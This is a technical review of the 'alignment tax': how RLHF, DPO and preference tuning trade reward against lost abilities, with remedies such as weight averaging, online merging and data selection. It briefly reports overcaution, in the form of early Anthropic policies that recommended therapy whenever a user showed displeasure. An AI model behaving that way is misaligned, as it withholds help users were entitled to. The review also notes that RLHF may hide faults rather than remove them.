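People who hope for a negative alignment tax argue that developers under competitive pressure will adopt safety methods that improve their product, whatever they think about risk. RLHF looks like an example, since the leading developers adopted it largely because customers preferred the results. Bai and colleagues thought the gains in their large models left "little reason to deploy" a model without alignment training.

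Much of the disagreement is about the baseline. A raw model often fails to do what a user asks, so almost any training in following instructions will make it more useful. A developer who did not care about safety would still do that training and leave out only the harmlessness part. The fair comparison is therefore with a model trained for helpfulness alone. Anthropic built such models, and crowdworkers preferred them on helpfulness to models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

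Part of that loss came from how Anthropic collected its data. Because the red-teaming crowdworkers always picked the more harmful answer, the reward model learned what to avoid but very little about how to handle a harmful request well. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues expected better data to help, but they still thought the tension was real and that caution might reduce performance "on the margin". Their results support a bonus from training for helpfulness and harmlessness together, relative to a raw model, and a tax from training for harmlessness, relative to a helpful-only model.

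Some critics accept the benchmark gains but doubt that they matter much for safety. A technique can raise average capability while the safest advanced systems remain harder to build than dangerous ones. RLHF also rewards answers in which people notice no faults, so it may hide faults as well as remove them. If the same money would buy more capability when spent another way, a competitive developer still gives up some capability by spending it on alignment.

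Anthropic's results are also hard to compare across sizes. Every model got the same training recipe, so the small and large policies ended up with different amounts of alignment as well as different scores. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) proposes measuring the capability lost when a model reaches a fixed safety target. In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Canale held the target fixed and measured the computing power needed to reach it. Correcting false answers took about the same amount at every size, while correcting risky stated attitudes took about three times as much for a model ten times as large. Results were inconclusive for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The computing power needed in this pilot grew more slowly than model size, which is encouraging, but the pilot did not measure how the corrections affected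 other abilities.

### Counting answers lost and gained

A single benchmark score can hide losses, as can an average over several benchmarks. Suppose that after tuning, a model misses 10 questions on a 100-question test that it used to answer correctly, and correctly answers 12 that it used to miss. Its score rises by 2 points, but a user who relied on one of the 10 lost answers is worse off. Harmon and colleagues therefore compared nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after a stage of training, question by question.

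Lucky guesses complicate the count, because a model that guessed right before tuning and wrong afterwards has not forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. For every k − 1 wrong guesses there should then be one lucky one. If a is the share of questions answered correctly, the share of lucky answers before tuning, and the share of answers that should be lost by chance, are

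$$x = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}, \qquad F_{\text{chance}} = x\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

They subtract the losses expected by chance from the observed losses. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a test with four options, about 6.7% of the original answers were lucky guesses, and 30% of those, or 2% of all questions, should go wrong by chance. The observed loss of 10% then becomes 8%. (The paper's version of this example gives about 6%, which does not follow from its formula.) They subtract the same amount from the gains, so the net change stays the same.

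The correction is probably too small in principle. It assumes that questions the model guessed at before are no harder for it afterwards than any others. But a model whose knowledge had not changed would guess again and get three quarters of those questions wrong. At a steady 80% accuracy, it would lose 5% of answers by chance, and the formula removes only 1.3%. In practice, the remaining noise looks modest. A stricter count, using only answers on which two runs agreed, showed the same trends. For a 32-billion-parameter model that seems to have barely changed with extra training, the corrected figures were 1.3% lost and 1.4% gained.

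The table gives the corrected results, as percentages of all questions, for two families of Qwen2.5 models. Each row compares raw models with their instruction-tuned versions. The coder models had extra pretraining on code before instruction tuning.

| Parameters | General: lost | Gained | Net | Coder: lost | Gained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8.5 | 10.5 | +2.0 | 13.0 | 7.4 | −5.6 |
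| 7 billion | 8.2 | 11.0 | +2.8 | 10.9 | 9.3 | −1.6 |
| 14 billion | 8.0 | 8.9 | +0.9 | 8.9 | 8.6 | −0.3 |
| 32 billion | 6.7 | 8.2 | +1.5 | 8.4 | 7.6 | −0.8 |

The general models show a bonus at every size, including 3 billion parameters, so the turning point at 10 billion does not hold for all language models. The coder models look more like Anthropic's, with a large tax at 3 billion and almost none from 14 billion up.

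Larger models did forget less, as Bai and colleagues supposed, and the effect is clearer as a share of what each model had learned before tuning. Harmon and colleagues estimate that the raw 3-billion-parameter general model had truly learned 50.2% of the answers and the 32-billion one 72.3%. The small model therefore lost about 17% of its learned answers in tuning, and the large one about 9%. The large model's loss is still substantial, even though its average rose.

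The losses also varied by task group and model size. In logic, they fell from 10.9% in the smallest general model to 4.6% in the largest. In the group labelled "knowledge", they rose from 6.8% at 3 billion parameters to 23.4% at 14 billion, then fell to 15.3% at 32 billion. The labels are only a rough guide to what was tested. The "knowledge" group includes an object-counting task, and the "culture" group, which also had large losses, consists of two tasks about sports and film recommendations.

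Some of the lost abilities may be suppressed rather than erased. The raw models were prompted with worked examples, while the tuned models were given instructions and reasoned step by step. When Harmon and colleagues gave code- and maths-specialised raw models the chat-style prompt instead, apparent forgetting rose sharply, mainly because the answers came out in the wrong format. The comparison also covers all of instruction tuning, so it cannot isolate the effect of the preference stage.

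### Large models in 2026

In newer comparisons of raw and tuned models, the effect of size depends on what is measured. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) treats the uncertainty that instruction tuning removes from creative writing as an alignment tax. Within three families of open models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, this tax was smaller in larger models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested how well models predict people's behaviour. Raw models did better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison, at small and large sizes, although the average differences were small. The gap widened from one generation of Qwen models to the next.

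*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea that large models get a bonus from tuning. The researchers compared 14 raw models of 3 to 35 billion parameters with their tuned versions on tasks that require several steps of tool use, such as finding and buying a product in a simulated web shop. Each model had up to 128 attempts at each task. The tuned models did better on a single attempt, but given enough attempts, the raw models usually solved more tasks.

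On the shopping tasks, tuning raised the share of tasks that the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 solved every time from 0% to 26%, but it also raised the share that the model never solved from 12.4% to 44%. Larger raw models overtook their tuned versions in fewer attempts. The raw 4-billion-parameter Gemma had not caught up after 128 attempts, while the 31-billion-parameter model needed about three.

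Oh and colleagues summarise the effect as a "sharpening tax", which compares how much the raw and tuned versions of a model gain from extra attempts. At 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. That figure overstates the problem, because a model that starts low has more room to gain. The tax would be positive if a raw model climbed from 10% to 50% and the tuned one from 50% to 60%, even though the tuned model is better throughout. Cases where raw models overtake tuned ones are stronger evidence.

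These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter code model, which kept its lead through 100 attempts. The tasks and training differ. Developers of the newer models have not fully disclosed their training methods, which may include a lot of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so preference tuning may not be the cause. The raw models were also given a simple system prompt and more lenient parsing of their tool commands. The tuned models ran without these aids, which made them worse, and with step-by-step thinking switched off. Still, someone who can check results automatically and make several attempts may do better with a large raw model than with its tuned version.

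## OpenLLaMA-3B: more reward, more forgetting, and the effect of averaging weights

A developer can undo part of the alignment tax after training by averaging the tuned model's parameters with those of the model it started from. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that averaging gave a better compromise between reward and forgetting than nearly all the other remedies tested. But the models were small, and a comparison by Alibaba researchers the same year was much less favourable to averaging.

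Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) began with supervised fine-tuning. In *Speciality vs Generality*, they trained Galactica, a science model with 1.3 billion parameters, on medical exam questions. Its performance fell most on the tasks least like those questions, such as following general instructions. Averaging the model's old and new weights gave the best overall balance between specialised and general performance. They then rewrote the paper around RLHF.

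### Reward against forgetting

For the RLHF experiments, Lin and colleagues chose OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, partly because its pretraining data is public. They first fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the alignment tax relative to this fine-tuned model, so it excludes anything the model lost during this fine-tuning. For preference data, they used Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness dataset.

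Most of the experiments used rejection sampling fine-tuning (RSF) instead of PPO. In each round, the policy generates 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model selects the highest-scoring answer to each, and the policy is fine-tuned on those 2,048 answers. A full run has ten rounds. The basic method has no KL penalty.

The team tested reading comprehension with SQuAD and DROP, and translation with French sentences from WMT 2014. They measured common sense with four multiple-choice tests: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, RACE (school reading exams) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks). As the reward rose, reading and translation got steadily worse. Common-sense accuracy rose at first and then fell.

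The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them. In the plots that compare remedies, the reward axis runs from about 5 to 7, reading from 11 to 18 F1, translation from 5 to 30 BLEU, and common sense from 53.8% to 55.2%. Those ranges cover every policy in the comparison, so they give only a rough idea of how much plain RSF lowered the benchmark scores. Still, translation was clearly far more affected than common sense. InstructGPT showed a similar pattern, with HellaSwag falling least.

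The reading scores are very low even at the top of the range and, as with InstructGPT, some of the loss could come from a change in answer style. The reward is also an imperfect measure because it comes from the researchers' own reward model rather than from people, so a policy trained to raise it can score higher without producing answers that people like more.

### Penalties, low-rank updates and replay

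Every remedy in the main comparison reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. The simplest, early stopping, uses the policy from an earlier round, so it loses any reward the later rounds would have added.

Two other methods penalize the policy for moving its parameters away from the reference model's. The L1 penalty grows with the size of each change and the L2 penalty with its square. Both penalize changes that increase reward as well as changes that only harm French performance, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the harm also blocks some of the learning. Knowledge distillation has a similar drawback, although it penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities instead of its parameters.

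Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how training can change the model. It freezes the original weights and learns an addition to each matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, a rank of 16 leaves 96,000 numbers to train instead of 9 million. This limits both how much the model can forget and how much it can learn. Lin and colleagues needed a rank of 512 to get a reasonable reward when they applied LoRA only to the feed-forward layers, but a rank of 16 was enough when they included the attention layers.

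They tested PPO with KL penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty partly reduced the loss in reading comprehension, but averaging weights gave a much better trade-off between reward and forgetting. Below 0.05, training collapsed before the policy reached its highest reward, so the comparison provides little evidence about weak penalties like Anthropic's.

Replay, which mixes random pretraining text into RLHF training, was the strongest competitor to weight averaging. It beat averaging on reading comprehension but lost to it on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues suggest that a random sample may contain too little text relevant to some abilities. They tried samples from a quarter of the size of the RLHF data to four times its size. The RLHF data came to 400 million tokens, so the largest sample was 1.6 billion, or about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens.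 (The paper gives 0.03%, which is the share for 400 million.) These results are consistent with the InstructGPT result, since OpenAI showed that replay helps but didn't compare it with averaging.

### Averaging the weights

Averaging takes two sets of parameters of the same shape, one from before RLHF and one from after, and combines them number by number:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = a\,\theta_{\text{before}} + (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

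If a weight was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.60 after it, then a = 0.2 gives 0.58. The averaged model is the tuned policy at a = 0 and the reference model at a = 1. It is a single model, so it takes no more compute to run than either original. One training run gives a range of compromises between the two models, and a developer can choose among them by testing a few values of a.

If reward and benchmark scores both changed in a straight line with a, averaging would be a poor bargain, because giving back 20% of the forgetting would cost 20% of the reward gain. It works better when the curve bends. Suppose the reward has levelled off by the end of training, so that the reward lost grows with a², and suppose the old abilities are equally flat near the reference model, so that forgetting grows with (1 − a)². For an invented policy whose reward rose from 5 to 7 while its reading score fell from 17 to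 12, the results would be:

| a | Reward | Reading (F1) | Share of reward gain kept | Share of forgetting undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 12.0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6.92 | 13.8 | 96% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 6.68 | 15.2 | 84% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 6.28 | 16.2 | 64% | 84% |
| 1 | 5.00 | 17.0 | 0% | 100% |

The first step away from the tuned policy loses little reward, and later steps lose more. Lin and colleagues recommend a = 0.2, which they say consistently reduced the alignment tax without hurting alignment.

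That advice depends on which model's weights the ratio multiplies. In the 2024 paper's formula, it multiplies the tuned model's weights, while in the 2023 version it multiplies the original model's, as above. Only the 2023 convention fits the plots, where ratios of 0.2 to 0.4 correspond to rewards near the top of the range.

The comparison with other remedies is slightly biased towards averaging. Trying another value of a takes no training, whereas each new penalty strength needs its own training run. The team tried only three to five strengths of each penalty. The penalised models also learned from a fixed set of high-reward answers collected during an earlier RSF run, so the penalties could not affect which answers went into that set.

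### Why an average can beat a compromise

Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why averaging might sometimes improve both abilities at once. They consider two simple classifiers that each rely on n features, of which they share n_o, and each feature fails with probability p. One classifier might recognise a dog by its shape and the other by its fur. If both do the same task, their accuracies are

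$$A_{\text{single}} = F_p\big((1-p)\sqrt{n}\big), \qquad A_{\text{avg}} = F_p\!\left((1-p)\frac{\sqrt{2}\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right)$$

where F_p is an increasing function. Comparing the two expressions shows that the average performs like a single classifier with 2n²/(n + n_o) features. With 20 features each and none in common, it does as well as one with 40. With 10 in common the figure is about 27, and with all 20 in common it is 20, so averaging gains nothing. The extra features help because different features are unlikely to fail together. If the two tasks have no categories in common, averaging neither helps nor hurts in this model.

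Lin and colleagues apply this to RLHF by treating the benchmarks as one task and earning high reward as the other. The two tasks seem more alike in a network's early layers, which handle basic features such as word meanings. A better representation of words should help with both translation and chat, so averaging should help most in those layers.

The theory fits RLHF only loosely. A tuned policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the two probably share most of their features, which is the case where the predicted gain from averaging is smallest. The proof also concerns a one-layer classifier, while OpenLLaMA-3B has 26 layers and generates text. The theory's prediction about early layers is useful mainly because it is testable.

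They split the model into layers 1 to 8, 9 to 17 and 18 to 26, then averaged one group at a time and left the other two at their RLHF weights. The trade-offs differed clearly between the three groups. Averaging layers 1 to 8 raised both the reward and the reading score, at least at some ratios. The pattern also held for models trained with DPO and PPO.

### A separate ratio for each group of layers

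Heterogeneous model averaging (HMA) uses this finding by giving each group of layers its own ratio:

$$\theta^{[k]} = a_k\,\theta^{[k]}_{\text{before}} + (1-a_k)\,\theta^{[k]}_{\text{after}}, \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k = a$$

K is the number of groups, normally three. The paper's diagram shows an averaged model in which the pre-RLHF weights count for 70% in the early layers, 50% in the middle layers and 30% in the late ones, for a mean of 50%. HMA searches for the ratios that give the highest reward while keeping the mean fixed, on the assumption that a fixed mean will hold forgetting roughly constant.

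Finding those ratios by reinforcement learning would be laborious, so Lin and colleagues fit them to high-reward answers instead. The tuned policy answers the training prompts, and the researchers sample about 2,000 of the 5,000 answers with the highest rewards. They then adjust the ratios to make the sampled answers as probable as possible under the merged model, keeping the weights of the two original models fixed.

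HMA needs no examples of the abilities it is meant to preserve, which is an advantage because nobody can list everything a pretrained model can do. AdaMerging, an earlier method, also sets ratios by layer but fits them to data from particular tasks. When Lin and colleagues fitted it to reading comprehension, it did poorly on common sense.

HMA gave a better trade-off than a uniform ratio for models trained with RSF, DPO and PPO, but the assumption about the mean holds only roughly. Using six or nine groups instead of three gave HMA more ratios to adjust, which raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension at the same mean ratio. HMA still did better than uniform averaging with these larger numbers of groups.

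### Checks on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B

Lin and colleagues repeated the test on Zephyr-7B-β, a version of Mistral-7B trained with SFT and then DPO, and on a similar model built from Gemma-7B. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The HMA models have a mean ratio of 0.2.

| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA |
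|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 8.10 | 9.32 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Reading (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense (%) | 66.34 | 66.55 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

All eight scores rose, but the gains were modest in reading (1.3 to 1.5 points) and translation (0.6 to 0.7 points), and negligible in common sense. There is no sign in the win rates that HMA made the answers less appealing. The table doesn't include scores for the SFT models, so we can't tell from it how large the alignment tax was or how much of it HMA removed.

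It also leaves out uniform averaging because the team had a limited GPT-4 quota. They did compare the two methods on Zephyr-7B-β using PairRM, an open model that judges pairs of answers, and HMA did better. They acknowledge that HMA reduces the tax without eliminating it.

### Merging at every training step

Averaging weights after training can only mix two finished models. In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried merging at every training step instead, so that later training could adapt to it. Their method changes each update before applying it, as do the projection methods used in safety training.

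An ordinary optimizer such as AdamW computes an update Δθ from the preference loss and adds it to the parameters. Lu and colleagues also compute τ, the difference between the SFT model and the pretrained model it came from. Their main version, OnDARE, randomly sets most entries of both Δθ and τ to zero and adds a weighted sum of the rest:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + (1-\alpha)\,M(\Delta\theta) + \alpha\,M(\tau), \qquad \tau = \theta_{\text{SFT}} - \theta_{\text{pretrained}}$$

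M stands for the random dropping, and α here is the weight on τ. The second term pushes the policy a little further in the direction that SFT moved the model, wherever the policy is, whereas averaging pulls the policy back toward the SFT model. A second version, OnTIES, keeps the largest entries instead of random ones and resolves conflicts when the two changes have opposite signs.

The team trained three models with DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs ranked by GPT-4. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks in seven categories, including mathematics, coding and reading comprehension. "Averaged afterwards" in the table means a linear merge of the SFT and DPO models.

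| Model and measure | Reference | DPO with AdamW | Averaged afterwards | OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B, benchmarks | 41.8 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, benchmarks | 57.3 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, benchmarks | 57.7 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 3.99 | 4.79 | 3.83 | 4.84 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 10.71 | 11.66 | 10.01 | 11.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 22.92 | 24.10 | 24.12 | 25.67 |

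OnDARE has the best score in every row of this table, but ordinary DPO produced no average tax for it to remove. By the formula for F, the small Qwen model had no net change and the other two gained 1.1 and 0.3 points. DPO did cause losses in particular categories. On the small Qwen model, it lowered reading comprehension by 1.4 points and scores on agent tasks by 3.3. OnDARE more than recovered the reading loss but increased the agent-task loss by 1.7 points.

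Averaging the weights after DPO did badly here. On both Qwen models, it lowered AlpacaEval scores by more than DPO had raised them, and on Llama-3-8B, the averaged model had a lower benchmark average than either of the models combined to make it. This conflicts with Lin and colleagues' advice, though the two papers tested different models and data. A lack of forgetting may also explain part of the difference, since averaging can recover little when DPO has hardly lowered the old scores. The comparison did not include HMA.

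The evidence for online merging is weaker outside the main comparison. With IPO, a relative of DPO, OnDARE lowered the benchmark average from 58.1 to 57.0 and OnTIES lowered it to 57.3, though both slightly raised scores on MT-Bench, a chat test graded by GPT-4. With KTO, another relative, both methods improved both measures. The weight α also needs careful tuning. In runs on the small Qwen model, the best benchmark average was 41.8, at α = 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is no higher than AdamW's in the main comparison. Large values of α made training unstable.

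Merging less often, at intervals of up to 200 steps, lowered the MT-Bench score much more than the benchmark average. Frequent merging therefore seems to matter more for gaining reward than for preventing forgetting. Merging during training also helped when the KL penalty was very weak. At a DPO β of 0.001, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's MT-Bench score fell to 6.25 with AdamW but stayed above 6.9 with OnTIES. Merging during training takes extra memory because the optimizer has to store τ throughout, and it works with LoRA only if the reference model was itself built with LoRA.

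### Later work on merging

More recent papers apply merging to related problems, so they test these two methods only indirectly. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges models to counter the loss of calibration and reports a better frontier between alignment and calibration. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) merges already aligned models to balance helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It distinguishes conflicts among those three aims from the loss of pretrained abilities, so a good result there would not show that merging prevents forgetting.

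*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) compares several ways of repairing a model after supervised fine-tuning, including the weight averaging that Lin and colleagues used. It tests them on a severely damaged 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and a mildly damaged 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. It runs each method at its usual settings, which for averaging means an even split, and again with all the alternatives adjusted to undo the same amount of weight change. The second test matters because a method can appear to preserve more simply by undoing more of the training. Holding HMA's mean ratio fixed serves a similar purpose, but two merged models with the same mean ratio can still undo different amounts of the total weight change, because RLHF may have changed some layers more than others.

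## Direct preference optimization in 2026: which preference pairs and which tasks suffer

Averaging weights repairs a policy after training has damaged it. Two studies from the second half of 2026 examined the damage itself. Kim and colleagues found that some preference pairs cause far more forgetting than others. Yuan found that a single training run could leave one skill intact and badly damage another. Both studies used DPO on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and measured the alignment tax against a model that could already follow instructions.

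### Three features of a preference pair

Kim and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic's 2022 preference data, with about 43,000 pairs each for helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested for forgetting on MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and IFEval (instruction-following that a program can check). Their method, BALIGN, scores each pair's risk from its reference margin, length gap and word overlap with general data.

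The reference margin shows which answer the model favoured before training. It is the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token:

$$\Delta p_{\text{ref}} = a(y_w) - a(y_l), \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

where a(y) is an answer's average and |y| is its number of tokens. A large negative margin means that training has to overturn a strong tendency, which takes large parameter changes. A large positive margin means that the model already favours the preferred answer and has little to learn from the pair. DPO trains on such pairs anyway. Its loss depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, which is zero for every pair at the start, so all pairs begin with equal weight. For Llama, BALIGN treats a positive margin as three times as risky as a negative one of the same size.

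The length gap is the difference in token count between the two answers. Kim and colleagues measure word overlap by comparing each pair's prompt and preferred answer with a sample of general data, using TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to rarer words. They argue that pairs with unfamiliar vocabulary change different parameters from those that general tasks use, so the model can learn from these pairs with less interference.

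### How length enters the DPO margin

DPO training increases the margin m, which is h(y_w) − h(y_l), where h is the change in an answer's log-probability since the reference model. Each h is a sum over tokens, so it equals the answer's length ℓ times its average change per token, r̄. The margin then splits into two parts:

$$m = \ell_w \bar r_w - \ell_l \bar r_l = \underbrace{\frac{\bar r_w + \bar r_l}{2}\,(\ell_w - \ell_l)}_{\text{length part}} + \underbrace{(\bar r_w - \bar r_l)\,\frac{\ell_w + \ell_l}{2}}_{\text{quality part}}$$

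Multiplying out the right-hand side gives the left, because the mixed terms cancel. The quality part grows only when the preferred answer's tokens gain more, on average, than the rejected answer's. The length part can grow without any such difference. Suppose the preferred answer has 150 tokens and the rejected one 50, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The quality part is zero, yet the margin rises by 1. If the lengths are swapped, lowering every token's log-probability by 0.01 also raises the margin by 1, although both answers become less probable.

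Researchers first studied the length gap between paired answers as a cause of long-winded output. Park and Ermon (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that DPO exploits length, and their correction improved length-controlled win rates by up to 20%. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) proposed SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports answers 10 to 40% shorter, with better performance. Kim and colleagues extend the argument to forgetting, saying that a large length gap makes the parameter update bigger without adding information about what people prefer.

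DPO can also learn from surface differences other than length. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) first taught Llama-3.1-8B a set of facts that changed over time. They then built preference pairs that favored a reference answer over the model's own. In 85% of the pairs, the model's answer was correct and differed only in style. Standard DPO still penalized those answers, and accuracy fell from 88.5% to 73.8%. Reversing the preference in the style-only pairs, with a weight chosen to cancel the overall push on style, raised accuracy to 98.2%.

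On a separate reading test, SamPO's length correction scored 1.1 points higher than the model before preference training, while the full style correction scored 3.0 points higher. The preference stage barely changed general benchmark scores, though half of its training data was general preference data meant to prevent forgetting. Standard DPO instead damaged the model's knowledge of facts it had only just learned. The result for changing facts comes from a single run per method, but the same pattern appeared in two other models.

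### Training on one risk group at a time

To test each feature separately, Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs by risk, divided them into five equal groups and trained a separate Llama policy on each. In the table, "lost" is F, the mean drop on the five benchmarks, and "gained" is the rise in preference accuracy, both in percentage points. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which the policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

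| Risk group | Reference margin: lost | Gained | Length gap: lost | Gained | Word overlap: lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.08 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 3.20 | 0.95 | 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 | 0.82 | 2.95 | 1.43 | 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 | 1.77 | 2.26 | 0.73 | 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 3.20 | 0.84 | 2.61 |
| Highest | 3.48 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 3.12 | 0.85 | 1.67 |

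As the risk score for the reference margin increases, forgetting rises from 0.08 to 3.48 points, with most of the increase in the highest-risk group. That group also produced the smallest gain, so a developer would lose little by dropping it. Forgetting also rises with the length gap, but less steadily.

Word overlap had no clear effect on forgetting, although pairs with more overlap taught the policy less. This doesn't fit the argument about separate parameters, which predicts that overlapping pairs should also do more damage. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) give another reason to doubt that argument in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on one set of preferences and then another, and found that the later updates were nearly at right angles to the earlier objective. Preference accuracy on helpfulness pairs still fell from 66.1% to 55.4% after harmlessness training,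 so updates that don't directly oppose an earlier skill can evidently still weaken it.

The differences among the safer groups are too small to interpret. Solving one more of HumanEval's 164 problems raises the five-benchmark mean by 0.12 points, and the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. A loss of 3.48 points is harder to attribute to chance.

### Less data, or better data

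BALIGN puts the three risk scores on a common scale, adds them up, and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest totals. Calculating the scores takes at most one pass of the data through the reference model. The table compares training on these pairs with training on all the pairs and on a random 5%.

| Model and data | All pairs: lost | Gained | Random 5%: lost | Gained | Selected 5%: lost | Gained |
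|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.93 | 10.82 |
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 | 3.76 | 2.09 | 3.16 | 0.86 | 4.61 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 | 8.06 | 0.70 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 8.37 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 | 3.33 | 1.13 | 1.92 | 0.38 | 3.39 |

Most of the reduction in forgetting comes from training on less data. For Llama on harmlessness, training on a random 5% of the pairs achieves 97% of BALIGN's reduction. In the other three rows the share is between 58% and 73%, so careful selection also helps there. Selection more consistently increases the alignment gain, which for Llama on harmlessness is 10.82 points with selected pairs and 7.00 with random ones.

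Runs with less data also trained for fewer updates. Every run went through its pairs three times in batches of 128, or about 1,000 updates for the full harmlessness set and 50 for a 5% sample. Stopping a full-data run after 50 updates would have shown whether the number of pairs matters or only the number of updates.

A small dataset can still do a lot of damage. Selective DPO, an earlier method, keeps the pairs on which DPO-trained models have the lowest validation loss. When this method was also limited to 5% of Llama's harmlessness data, the model lost 5.41 points, as much as with all the data, and gained 10.53. These easy pairs may include many that the reference model already ranked correctly.

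Researchers who select pairs only for alignment disagree about which to keep. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) found that under standard DPO, pairs with large score gaps gave better AlpacaEval win rates than pairs with small ones. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends pairs with small gaps, but it calculates the gap from how an already aligned policy differs from its reference model. Both gaps differ from BALIGN's reference margin. The Selective DPO result suggests that a developer who looks only at alignment scores could choose a very damaging set of pairs without noticing.

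Training on all the harmlessness pairs lowered Llama's scores by 8.3 points on GSM8K, 6.4 on IFEval and 3.1 on MMLU. Part of an IFEval loss can come from shorter answers. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), one round of supervised fine-tuning shortened a model's average IFEval answer from 1,721 characters to 572. The size of the tax also varies between DPO projects. *RoadMapper* (2026) used DPO to train the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 for planning research, and GSM8K accuracy fell by only 1.7 points.

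BALIGN's results may somewhat overstate how well it works. Kim and colleagues tuned its settings on held-out parts of the five benchmarks they used for the final test, and its word-overlap score draws on the same kinds of data, so it may protect other abilities less well. Both models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the preference data is four years old. Preference accuracy is also a limited measure of alignment because it assesses the ranking of two fixed answers, not what the policy writes.

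### When preferred answers become less probable

Preference accuracy can rise while the preferred and rejected answers both become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". It is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, but it can also go to answers with the opposite meaning.

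They showed this by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. A model represents each word as a vector, and the training moves the model in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Subtracting "Never" from "No" removes most of what the two vectors share, and what remains can point toward an unrelated or opposite word.

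For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's hidden vectors, its internal state before each token. If H_w and H_l are the sums of those vectors over the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Pairs with higher scores caused larger drops in the preferred answer's probability. A long rejected answer raises the score because hidden vectors for different answers tend to point in broadly similar directions. When the rejected answer is long, lowering the probability of every token also increases the DPO margin.

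The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, using pairs of its own answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to teach refusal. Keeping just the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate more than adding an SFT term to the loss did.

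BALIGN could miss this problem. Two similar refusals of equal length would usually have a small reference margin and no length gap, so the pair would look safe on both scores. Kim and colleagues did not report refusal rates, and their accuracy measure can't show whether displacement occurred. A filter that combined BALIGN's scores with CHES would be worth testing.

### One domain, three tasks

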